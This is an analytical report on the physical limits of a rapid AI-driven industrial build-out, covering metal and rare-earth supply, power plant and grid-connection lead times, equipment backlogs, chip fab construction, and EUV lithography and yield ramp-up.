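That estimate doesn't apply to an industrial explosion, because scrap comes from products made when the economy was smaller. If products last 30 years, perfect recycling could meet almost half of demand if demand grows by 2.5% a year, but only about a billionth if demand has doubled every year over that time. Products that last only a year are an exception. Even if output doubled every year, recycling worn-out products could supply half the metal needed for the next year's production.

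Idle plants can restart within a year or so. The world's aluminium smelters could have made 5.7 million tonnes more in 2025 than they did, according to Merrill's figures. The owner of one smelter in South Carolina announced in August 2025 that it would restart more than 50,000 tonnes of capacity and reach full production by mid-2026. American steelmakers produced 82 million tonnes but had capacity for about 105 million. Some mines are idle too. USGS's *Iron Ore* (2026) reports that a company idled one Minnesota mine and part of another in March 2025. Together the two mines can produce 10 million tonnes a year.

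Expanding a site that already operates, known as brownfield expansion, avoids the search for a deposit and can often use the existing roads and processing plant. USGS's *Bauxite and Alumina* (2026) reports that in June 2025 miners began digging within the enlarged boundaries of a bauxite mine near Boddington, Australia, to supply an existing refinery. But some expansion only makes up for losses elsewhere. Copper output in the Democratic Republic of Congo rose by about 210,000 tonnes in 2025, while Indonesia's fell by 300,000 and the world total stayed at about 23 million. Flanagan also notes falling ore grades at several American mines.

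Copper was likely to be scarce even without an AI-driven boom. *Acid test*, a Mining.com article, reports that the IEA expects mines to supply about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035, based on current projects and policies. The previous year's forecast was a 30% shortfall.

Undeveloped deposits could supply much more copper, but only through new mines. If each of the 162 major copper deposits not yet in production yielded 150,000 tonnes a year, they would add about 24 million tonnes a year, roughly doubling world output. Doubling output again would take about another 48 million tonnes a year.

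### The cost of poorer deposits

Miners tend to use the best deposits first, so rapid growth would push them towards poorer ore and deeper wells. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this by raising the capital that extraction needs per unit of output. The table shows the resulting annual growth rates, starting from 0.79 with plants running round the clock.

| Industry affected | Twice the capital | Five times | Ten times |
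|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ore mining | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All extraction, including coal and stone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If all extraction needed twice as much capital, the economy's doubling time would rise from about ten and a half months to twelve. Oil and gas account for about 60% of the lost growth because they use far more capital than metal mining does.

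The multipliers for metals come from ore grades. If ore contains half as much copper, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and Binder assumes it needs about twice the equipment. Copper mines now work ore with about 0.5% copper. In an economy twice as large, the marginal grade would fall to about 0.37%, and capital needs per tonne would rise by a factor of 1.4. At ten times today's economy, the grade would be about 0.15% and capital needs would be 3.3 times today's. Capital needs for iron would rise by a factor of only 1.4, because even poor iron ore is nearly half as rich as the best. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

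This method stops working for copper soon after that. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal is mostly scattered through ordinary minerals instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Ten times today's economy is only a little over three doublings away, so in a long explosion most wiring would have to be aluminium.

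Oil would run short earlier. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, while about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Coal and gas can be turned into liquid fuel, but the economy would more likely electrify, which would slow growth.

### When poorer ore also means later ore

In these calculations, a poorer deposit costs more to mine because it needs more trucks and crushers, but it doesn't take longer to open. This assumption is reasonable while existing mines and metal diverted from other uses can meet demand, but not once total output has to double.

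Suppose the build-out uses 1 million tonnes of copper in its first year and doubles its use every year. In the fifth year it needs 16 million tonnes, just within the 17 million that might be diverted from buildings and transport. In the sixth year it needs 32 million, which is more than all the copper refined today. Other supplies would have to provide 15 million tonnes of that, and 47 million tonnes in the seventh year.

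If new mines took two years to open, companies would have to start on the first ones in the fourth year, when the build-out was using only 8 million tonnes and copper might still look plentiful. If they took sixteen years, companies would have to start a decade before the build-out began. Mining companies could start early if they expected the boom, but they would be risking billions of dollars on a forecast. The alternative is to open mines much faster, starting with deposits that companies have already drilled.

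More generally, if use starts at *a* tonnes a year and doubles annually, a fixed supply of *A* tonnes a year is enough for about log₂(*A*/*a*) years. Because of the logarithm, extra metal doesn't delay a shortage by much. Adding 6 million tonnes a year from scrap and expanded mines to the 17 million above would delay it by about five months. Cutting the copper in each watt of solar power about 21-fold, from today's level to that of the minimal design, would delay a shortage caused by solar power by more than four years. Research into designs that use less copper could therefore matter more in the early years than opening mines, and AI could plausibly speed up that research.

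How soon total metal output must rise also depends on where the build-out happens. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, smelting and other basic metal production make up 6.7% of output, 11 times their present share in the United States. In the transition model, American metal output doubles within months while net imports stay fixed, which is too soon for any new mine to open. The world would need a smaller shift, because the United States makes only about 4% of the world's steel and China makes about half. An American build-out that could import metal, or one in China, would have more time before it needed new mines.

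### Rare earths for robot motors

A metal with a small market can run short even when the total tonnage of metals looks sufficient. Most robot motors use strong magnets made with neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earth metals. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working when they get hot. Alden estimates in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* that a humanoid robot needs 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium and praseodymium and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium.

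At the middle of those ranges, a hundred million robots would need about 92,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, slightly more than the 87,000 tonnes sold in 2024. They would also need about 5,700 tonnes of dysprosium, while the dysprosium and terbium sold that year were equivalent in use to about 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium. These metals make up less than 2% of the robots' weight and would barely show up in Binder's tables.

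USGS figures put rare earth reserves at more than 85 million tonnes, compared with 390,000 tonnes mined in 2025, but 270,000 tonnes of that year's output came from China. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, notes that Chinese export controls on dysprosium and terbium were still in force at the end of 2025, and that recyclers recover only small quantities from old magnets. Rare earths also occur together in proportions that miners can't choose. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that getting enough dysprosium could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, many of which would have no buyers.

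A fast build-out doesn't always need new mines. Miners outside China and Myanmar already produce about 16,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, but companies outside China refine only about 7,800 tonnes. More refineries could double that refined supply without new mining. Diverting every magnet from new electric cars would also free enough dysprosium and terbium for another 26 million robots a year.

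Robot makers can also use fewer of these magnets. Motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about 30% heavier for the same turning force. Alden thinks they would probably work in most joints, but less well in hands. Stronger gearing lets a smaller magnet move the same limb, but increases demand for precision reducers. Alden doubts that reducers are holding back Western robot makers, while Denain and Rivière rank them as the part closest to limiting production. Making a hundred million humanoids a year would take about 200 times as many reducers as the world makes now.

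## How long power plants take to build, by technology

Energy takes longer to double than machinery or metals in Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, even though new capital in the model starts work immediately. Real power plants take from a few months to 17 years to build. Before construction, developers usually spend years getting permits and a grid connection agreement.

The table gives rough ranges in years for commercial plants. They are round numbers for comparison, not averages from one dataset. "Fast" means the time experienced builders take in good conditions.

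| Technology | Before construction | Typical construction | Fast construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5–10 | 6–10 | 5 |
| Coal | 2–5 | 3–5 | 2 |
| Gas | 2–4 | 2–3 | 1.5 |
| Large hydro | 5–10 | 5–10 | 4 |
| Offshore wind | 5–9 | 2–4 | 1.5 |
| Onshore wind | 3–8 | 1–2 | 0.5 |
| Solar farm | 1–4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3 |
| Battery | 1–3 | 0.5–1 | 0.3 |

Builders' schedules predict opening dates well for solar farms but poorly for reactors. American researchers found that nuclear plants opened 35 months late on average, hydroelectric plants 27 months late and geothermal plants 11 months late (pv magazine, 2025). Solar farms usually opened early or about a month late.

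Between 2005 and 2022, the average time from permit to commissioning rose by half a year for solar projects and by about a year for onshore wind. These figures come from an ETH Zurich study of 12,475 renewable projects in 48 countries, reported in pv magazine's *PV commissioning times up by 6 months over past 20 years* (2024). Experienced developers were faster, while project size made no significant difference. In Australia, lead times for 170 wind and solar projects improved overall, although the final commissioning step got longer for solar, according to Western Sydney University's *Australian first study reveals renewable energy project lead-times*.

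For wind, most of the time comes before construction. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition that studies how to cut emissions, estimates that simpler planning and permitting could shorten an offshore wind project from 12 years to 5.5 and an onshore one from 10 years to 4.5, according to the Energy Institute's *Wind and solar development time could be halved*. In the United States, federal environmental review seems to matter less. *How Long Does It Take?* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) found that almost two-thirds of the solar and wind projects that needed a review completed it in one to two years, and that most of the renewable capacity that opened from 2010 to 2023 didn't need one.

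### Site work and factory work

Most of a solar farm is made in factories before it reaches the site. Crews then drive steel posts into the ground, bolt on frames and panels, and connect the cables. Many crews can work on different rows at once, and a mistake in one row doesn't stop work on the others. Batteries arrive in containers that need little more than a concrete pad and a cable.

A gas turbine also comes from a factory, but workers have to assemble much of the plant around it. Most large gas plants use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so they need a boiler and a cooling system. A coal plant's boiler is much bigger, often taller than a twenty-storey building, and welders join most of its pipes on site.

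Dams need the most work on the ground. The builder digs tunnels to carry the river around the site, excavates down to solid rock, and pours the dam in layers. Concrete gives off heat as it hardens, so a single huge pour would crack. Floods can stop the work for months. Offshore wind farms need less digging, but few ships can lift the largest turbines, and only in calm weather.

Reactors require heavy site work and unusually strict inspection. Only a few forges in the world can make the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Inspectors examine safety-related welds with X-rays or ultrasound, and the builder must keep records that trace the metal to its maker. If a part differs from the approved drawing, the crew must redo it or get the change approved, while the work that depends on it waits. This happened repeatedly at the Vogtle plant in the United States.

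The next table sorts the main sources of delay for each technology by cause.

| Technology | Thinking work | Permission and money | Supply | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Detailed drawings, inspection records | Licence, finance, approval of changes | Forgings, qualified welders | Thick concrete, start-up tests |
| Coal | Boiler and plant design | Pollution permits, finance | Boiler parts, welders | Foundations, first heating of the boiler |
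| Gas | Plant design, grid studies | Air permit, grid agreement | Turbines, transformers | Foundations, test runs |
| Hydro | Geological studies | Resettlement, water rights, finance | Tunnelling crews | Excavation, cooling concrete, filling the reservoir |
| Wind | Site layout, grid studies | Planning consent, grid agreement | Transformers, cranes, ships | A year or more of wind measurements, weather at sea |
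| Solar and batteries | Site layout, grid studies | Land, grid agreement | Transformers | A few weeks of groundwork and testing |

Physical processes take so little time for solar farms and batteries that if a project has a long lead time, nearly all of it must come from the other three columns. Reactors and dams have large entries in every column. Better planning could still save a lot of time at reactor sites, because incomplete drawings and missing records cause much of the rework.

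### One reactor design in several countries

Countries have built the same reactor designs at very different speeds. The times below run from the first concrete for the reactor building to the first grid connection, so they include commissioning.

| Reactor | Design | Country | Started | Connected | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taishan 1 | EPR (French) | China | 2009 | 2018 | 8.6 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | EPR | Finland | 2005 | 2022 | 16.6 |
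| Flamanville 3 | EPR | France | 2007 | 2024 | 17.0 |
| Sanmen 1 | AP1000 (American) | China | 2009 | 2018 | 9.2 |
| Vogtle 3 | AP1000 | United States | 2013 | 2023 | 10.1 |
| Shin Kori 3 | APR1400 (Korean) | South Korea | 2008 | 2016 | 7.2 |
| Barakah 1 | APR1400 | United Arab Emirates | 2012 | 2020 | 8.1 |
| Zhangzhou 1 | Hualong One (Chinese) | China | 2019 | 2024 | 5.1 |

China built the EPR in half the time France took, partly because it started later and learned from the troubles in Finland and France. But the technology was largely the same, so at least eight years of the French schedule came from how people designed, managed and carried out the work.

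China does not build every reactor quickly. Sanmen 1, an AP1000, took only about a year less than Vogtle 3, partly because the new design's coolant pumps failed in testing and their American maker had to rework them. Even experienced builders lose years on a design nobody has built before. Zhangzhou 1, which followed several earlier reactors of the same type, took five years.

France once built quickly too, finishing many of its standard 900-megawatt (MW) reactors in five to six years around 1980. It had a steady run of similar projects then, as China does now. It later spent more than twelve years on the first reactor of a new, larger design. China accounted for 51 of the world's 104 reactor start-ups in the past two decades, according to World Nuclear Industry Status Report figures cited in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). It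 also accounted for nine of 11 construction starts worldwide in 2025 (RenewEconomy) and had 37 reactors under construction by September 2026 (bne IntelliNews). A welding crew there can move from one reactor to the next, while the crews at Vogtle and Flamanville worked in countries that had hardly started a reactor in years.

Cutting the time from 17 years to five therefore seems to depend mostly on practice. Cutting it much below five would probably require building differently, such as making more of the reactor in a factory. The small American test reactors of 2026 are weak evidence about how quickly anyone could build a power station.

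### How grid connection works

Before a new power plant in the United States can supply the grid, its developer has to request a connection from the grid operator, which runs the regional network. Engineers simulate what would happen if the new plant ran at full power and a line or another plant failed. If a line would overload, they plan an upgrade, estimate its cost and decide who should pay. After the developer and the operator sign an interconnection agreement, they build the upgrades and the plant.

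The order of the studies causes much of the delay. Operators traditionally took requests one at a time, and each study assumed that earlier projects in the queue would be built, but most weren't. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) find in *Queued Up* that only 13% of the capacity that entered American queues between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, while developers had withdrawn 77%. A late withdrawal can force engineers to repeat the studies for projects further back. It can also raise the remaining projects' share of upgrade costs. If five projects split a $60 million upgrade equally, each owes $12 million, but if two leave, the other three owe $20 million each, and one of them may then leave as well.

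The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the American grid, changed the rules for grid connection requests in 2023. Operators now study requests in groups and face penalties for missing deadlines. They also demand larger deposits and proof that the developer controls the land, which should discourage speculative requests.

The median project that opened in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The studies may account for less than half of the 55 months. For the smaller set of projects with known agreement dates, the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months in 2024, up from 19 in 2015. A solar farm takes about a year to build, so other delays must follow the agreement. In California, where solar farms have recently taken more than four years from agreement to operation, Rand and colleagues attribute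 this largely to the time needed to get permits and find buyers for the power, and to unfinished transmission lines.

The wait also depends on the size of the plant. The table gives median months, and its two columns come from different sets of projects.

| Size of plant | Request to agreement | Request to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 MW | 12 | 18 |
| 5–20 MW | 18 | 32 |
| 100–200 MW | about 30 | 49 |
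| Over 200 MW | about 30 | 56 |

The time to reach an interconnection agreement jumps at 20 MW, where FERC's simpler procedure for small generators stops. It then hardly changes, even for plants more than ten times as large, so engineering work probably doesn't determine the time, which would otherwise keep rising with size. The American targets for 2030 are far shorter for systems on local distribution networks: a median of one day from request to agreement below 50 kW and less than 140 days above 5 MW (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026).

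### Texas and the recent improvement

Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's control, and uses an approach called "connect and manage", in which a new plant doesn't have to wait for upgrades to the wider network. When lines are full, the operator orders some plants to cut their output, so a plant may sometimes have power it can't sell. Since 2010, Texas projects have taken about 23 months on average to get a connection agreement. Other regions offer a similar basic service, but projects that choose it there still take 35 months, compared with 36 for full service, so the type of service alone doesn't explain why Texas is faster. A Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary of a proposed law puts the state's total advantage at about two years. The law would require other grid operators to offer a comparable service.

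Elsewhere the queues are now shrinking. In California, the capacity waiting fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that American projects opening in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025. Developers who gave up did so after 21 months instead of 35, so projects that won't be built take up less of engineers' time.

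Part of the reduction is administrative. In May, PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, removed 353 old requests totalling 43 GW because their developers had to apply again under the new rules. Even after signing an agreement, more than 40% of projects withdraw, according to the American Public Power Association.

Grid studies are mostly simulation and paperwork, so capable AI could plausibly finish one in days. Many operators have started using AI software for them. But a project that now takes 55 months would still take almost three years if the remaining 35 months stayed the same.

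### Backlogs for turbines and transformers

A developer with a permit and a grid agreement may still have no turbine. GE Vernova's backlog, including reservations, was 55 GW in mid-2025 and 62 GW that September (GE Vernova, 2025). It reached 83 GW by December and 116 GW by June 2026, more than double the level a year earlier. The shortage showed no sign of easing by late 2026. A German market report, *GE Vernova* (2026), puts the company's total third-quarter orders at $29.3 billion, up 96% on a year earlier, though that figure includes grid equipment and services as well as turbines.

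Making a large gas turbine, including the parts that take longest to make, takes roughly 12 to 18 months. Even at its planned 2028 output, the company would need almost five years to clear its backlog. A gas plant itself takes two or three years to build, so for a buyer at the back of the line, the turbine now determines when the plant can be finished.

Every kind of plant needs transformers to raise the voltage of its power so that it can travel long distances. In the early 2010s, American buyers usually waited five to sixteen months for a large transformer, including design and shipping. By 2025 the average wait was about two and a half years. The product had hardly changed, so most of the additional time must be spent waiting behind other orders.

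Three parts of the supply chain are especially hard to enlarge:

- Castings. The hottest turbine blades work in gas above the melting point of their own metal. Foundries cast them with internal cooling channels, often as a single crystal, and scrap those with flaws. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply the makers of jet engines.
- Electrical steel. A transformer's core consists of thin sheets of steel whose crystals all point the same way, which reduces energy losses. The United States has only one producer.
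- Test bays. Each large transformer has to withstand voltages well above its normal level before it leaves the factory. A factory can't ship units faster than its test bays can check them, however many coils its workers wind.

None of these steps takes years for a single item, but building more foundries, steel mills and transformer plants takes years. For example, StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript with a summary in Chinese, describes about $300 million of investment in the American and Mexican factories of Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy in 2025. Spending was due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028.

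Manufacturers also have good reasons to be cautious about adding capacity. Around 2000, American power companies ordered far more gas turbines than they turned out to need. In December 2017 General Electric, which then owned the business that became GE Vernova, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division as demand fell. If a company raised its output to 40 GW a year to clear a backlog of 116 GW, and new orders then settled at 15 GW a year, it would catch up in about four and a half years. After that, more than 60% of its capacity would be idle. Manufacturers can also profit from a shortage. According to the StatementDog summary, GE Vernova's reservations carried higher prices and margins than its existing orders.

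Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova had added hundreds of factory workers and machines by late 2025. Buyers could speed up expansion by paying for new factories in advance or signing contracts that outlast a boom. An industrial explosion would remove most of the doubt about future demand. Robots could also wind coils and inspect castings. The first expansions would still take a couple of years at today's pace, and the foundries and steel mills would have to grow at the same time.

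### Power at the data centre

Data-centre developers are reluctant to accept either wait, and high electricity prices alone have not brought them much new supply. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that PJM's 2026 auction for 2028 capacity attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, even though prices had hit the maximum for three years. Most projects need more than two years to get through the queue and obtain their equipment.

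Some developers have therefore put generators next to their data centres. In the summer of 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running its data centre in Memphis on trailer-mounted gas turbines, before the local utility could supply enough power. It also added large batteries to smooth the computers' changing demand. xAI saved time partly by starting before it had an air permit, which the county health department issued for 15 of the turbines in July 2025. Local groups objected to the pollution. Also in July 2025, Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it, said it could power a whole Oracle data centre within 90 days.

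Small turbines and fuel cells come in units that a lorry can carry, so they avoid the backlog for the largest turbines, but not all shortages. The StatementDog summary describes strong demand for turbines based on jet engines, which need the same kind of castings as larger turbines. Small units also tend to burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large plant. Reactors are unlikely to help soon. The campaign group WISE International (2025) argues that small reactors would take many years to arrive, while data centres need power now.

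Batteries can also shorten the wait for a grid connection. A grid often has enough capacity for a new data centre except during a few peak hours a year. If the owner agrees to use its own power in those hours, the utility may be able to connect the data centre before finishing any upgrades. In late 2025 Aligned Data Centers announced a 31 MW battery for this purpose at a site in the Pacific Northwest. A 100 MW data centre would need 400 megawatt-hours of storage to run without grid power for four hours, and it would also need generators for a cold spell of several days.

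Grid operators have begun to change their rules to allow such arrangements. In July 2026 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, said it would create a faster study process for large users that bring their own generation. It also plans to offer cheaper grid access that it can interrupt when lines are full.

An automated factory could even run entirely on its own solar panels and batteries, with no gas turbine or grid studies. Builders can already install both in about a year. But they require a lot of capital, which is why Binder's growth rate is so much lower for an economy that runs on them.

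## How long chip fabs take to build and bring to full output

A factory that makes its own electricity still needs chips for its robots and the computers that direct them. The most advanced chips come from fabs that cost more than $20 billion each, and a new fab can take a year or two after opening to reach full output. Even if robots could put up the building in a month, the owner would still have to wait for the machines that print the circuits and for results from test wafers.

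### From an empty site to full output

The table gives rough durations for a large, advanced fab on a new site. They are round numbers rather than averages from one dataset, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice, design, permits | 6–24 | Finding land with enough water and power, drawings, applications |
| Groundwork | 3–6 | Levelling, and foundations stiff enough to damp vibration |
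| Building and cleanroom | 12–18 | Steel, concrete, and filters that remove nearly all dust |
| Utilities | 6–12, mostly alongside the cleanroom | Very pure water, gases, chemicals, power |
| Tool installation | 6–12 | Placing, connecting and testing the machines |
| Qualification | 3–6 | Test wafers, then customers' checks of their own designs |
| Ramp-up | 12–24 | Raising the yield and adding tools |

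A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and holds about 2,000 tools, each with some 50 pipes and cables to connect. These figures come from Semiconductor Digest's report on an early 2025 industry meeting, where Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has helped build almost 300 fabs, described the work involved. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, 35 million hours is the work of about 5,500 people for 38 months, or 10,500 people for 20 months. Robots could plausibly provide the extra labor needed for the shorter schedule.

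The building accounts for only $4–6 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on tools. An owner can therefore put up the building early and leave it empty until customers appear, without risking most of the money.

### Construction speed by country

The best international comparison, now fairly old, is *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to first production. Averages ranged from 19 months in Japan to 26 in Southeast Asia, with the Americas at 24.

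Building a fab in the United States took 22 months in the 1990s and 30 months in the 2010s. In the 2010s, it took 21 months in Taiwan and 22 in China. Between those two decades, the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22 in the United States and rose from 14 to 95 in China. Size made little difference to construction time, presumably because more crews can work at once in a larger building. Fabs designed for at least 100,000 wafers a month averaged between 22 and 24 months in each of the five places that built them, which did not include the United States.

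These figures leave out the time spent on design and permits. They also exclude expansions of existing fabs, which is how leading companies often add capacity. In Blaschitz's more recent numbers, which include design and permits, a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe before it can start making wafers, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20.

American fabs therefore take about nine months longer than Taiwanese ones in VerWey's data for the 2010s and about 18 months longer in Blaschitz's. This suggests that roughly half of the 18-month gap arises before construction starts, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the samples differ and Blaschitz's Taiwanese figure comes from a single project.

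### TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has built similar fabs at home and abroad, so its projects are more informative than national averages. Names such as "3-nanometre" now refer to generations of chip technology, not to the size of any part.

| Fab | Ground broken | Tools arrive | Volume production | Months to tools | Months from tools to volume |
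|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 (4 nm) | April 2021 | Early 2023 | Late 2024 | 21 | 22 |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan (older generations) | April 2022 | Late 2023 | End of 2024 | 20 | 12 |
| Arizona 2 (3 nm) | Late 2022 | Late 2026 | Second half of 2027 (target) | 47 | 7–14 |
| Arizona 3 (2 nm) | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (target) | 29 | No firm date |

*TSMC Arizona Fab*, by Blackridge Research, gives the start dates for the first and third Arizona fabs. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for tools at the second and third. TSMC reports when the first Arizona fab and the Kumamoto fab reached volume production.

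Arizona 1 and the Kumamoto fab took about the same time to get ready for tools. Most of the American delay came afterwards, when TSMC could not find enough workers experienced in installing them. Labour had already been short during construction. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* includes a report from 2022 that shortages would delay installation by about half a year, and that TSMC normally needs two years to build and equip a fab in Asia. The comparison slightly overstates Japan's advantage, because Kumamoto makes older generations of chip, which need fewer steps and simpler tools.

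TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by July 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025). In early 2025, TweakTown's *TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025* gave the end of March 2026 as the date for moving in equipment. By July 2026, the move-in had slipped to the fourth quarter of that year, so the finished building will have stood without production tools for more than a year. Using robots to build it twice as fast would therefore not have brought production forward.

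Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC nevertheless brought production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers pressed for it. If TSMC keeps to that date, it will go from tool arrival to volume production in about half the time it needed at Arizona 1. Experience seems to speed up installation and qualification but has not yet shortened the time before tools arrive.

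The largest plans mostly lack dates. In July 2026 TSMC committed another $100 billion for at least four more fabs, bringing its American commitment to $265 billion, according to James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the planned total at between six and more than ten fabs for advanced processors. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December without saying when production would start, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

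### Permits, experience and missing customers

Permitting delays American projects. The memory-chip maker Micron announced a group of fabs in New York State in October 2022 but did not break ground until January 2026, after a long environmental review. At the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, local officials worked out of a trailer to process the permits, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. State and local governments issue most of these permits. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* puts the share from the federal Environmental Protection Agency below 5%, so exempting fabs from federal review can remove only part of the wait.

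Blaschitz puts more weight on experience. Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western contractor would expect, because the crews "do it every day". Exyte's remedy is to simulate the whole fab during design and find design conflicts before construction starts. That might replace some of the experience that Western crews lack, though Exyte has an interest in selling these simulations.

Weak demand, rather than permits or inexperience, helps explain the longest delays. It is partly why Intel's Ohio fab won't open until at least 2030. Samsung began work in Taylor, Texas, in 2022 and planned to start production in 2024, but slowed down for lack of customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for chips from the site. TSMC gave no ramp-up schedule for its new Japanese and German fabs on the call where it said it was speeding up Arizona 2.

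Permits and inexperience probably each add between half a year and a year to a typical American fab, though delays are occasionally much longer, as in Micron's case. A lack of customers can add five years. An industrial explosion would presumably supply the customers, so the American projects that look slowest today are poor evidence of how fast anyone could build fabs during one.

### One supplier of lithography machines

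Advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. ASML (2026) gives its capacity for 2026 as about 65 machines. The Samsung engineer whose forecast appeared earlier put ASML's output at about 65 per quarter in one place and about 65 per year in another.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | Shipped |
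| 2026 | 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | 110 | Under study |

The 2025 figure is calculated from a SemiWiki report, which described an earlier target of 60 machines for 2026 as a 25% increase. The last two rows come from Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In October ASML said that even this output would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that it was looking for ways to exceed the planned increase for 2028. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

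Output that grows by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Newer models also process more wafers, so ASML expects 2027's machines to add about 45% more wafer capacity than 2026's. At that rate the capacity added each year would double in 1.9 years.

The world's total capacity grows more slowly, because each year's new machines add to a much larger existing stock. ASML's past sales add up to roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025 and 365 by the end of 2026. Doubling that stock during 2027 would take another 365, more than four times what ASML plans to ship. Upgrades to machines already in use would close some of the gap, but far from all of it.

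Buyers wait more than a year for an EUV machine from ASML, but assembly and testing recently took only about 22 weeks. The company is cutting that to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If each machine occupies clean-room space for 15.5 weeks instead of 22, the same space can produce 42% more machines a year. ASML can therefore expand without new clean rooms, although some of the gain may already be in the 2026 figure. Each machine is delivered in 40 freight containers, and engineers then need a few more months to set it up inside the fab.

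Suppliers are harder to speed up. ASML had 5,100 of them in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. heise online's *Lithography systems* names two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, as reasons ASML can raise production only gradually. Zeiss makes the mirrors, which have to be smooth to less than the width of an atom. Trumpf makes the laser that heats droplets of tin until they give off ultraviolet light. Each depends on its own specialised equipment and skilled staff, so a large expansion requires each level of the supply chain to expand in turn.

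Past caution also limits what ASML can do now. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* describes how the company could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom, and then prepared extra capacity to switch on when needed. That preparation is helping in 2026, but nobody had a reason to pay for enough capacity to handle a fourfold jump, so none was prepared on that scale.

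The plan for 2028 is for a little over half of the 200 machines a year that would have changed the Samsung engineer's forecast. But that plan reflects ordinary commercial demand, and ASML's repeated upward revisions this year suggest that the company was not close to a physical limit.

### Learning from wafers

A new fab also has to get its yield up. A chip usually fails if a serious defect lands anywhere on it. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres has a yield of about

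*Y* = e^(−*AD*).

Suppose engineers start with 0.8 defects per square centimetre and halve the number with every round of tests. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to process, so each round takes at least that long.

| Month | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
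| 9 | 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

The last round more than doubles the output of good AI chips without any new machines. Actual yields of large chips are higher than the formula implies, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones. In practice, yields also improve less regularly, and leading-edge companies have usually needed one to two years.

If engineers spend a month studying each batch and deciding what to change, they complete three rounds a year. AI that did this work in an afternoon would allow four. Faster analysis alone therefore adds only a third more rounds, although better analysis might also fix more problems in each one.

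A fab processes many batches of wafers at once. One that starts 30,000 wafers a month, in lots of 25, starts about 40 lots a day. Engineers can give different lots different settings and get results daily. They can also use what they learn from a late step on wafers that have not reached it yet. But to see how a change at an early step affects the finished chip, they have to wait for the wafers to go through the remaining steps.

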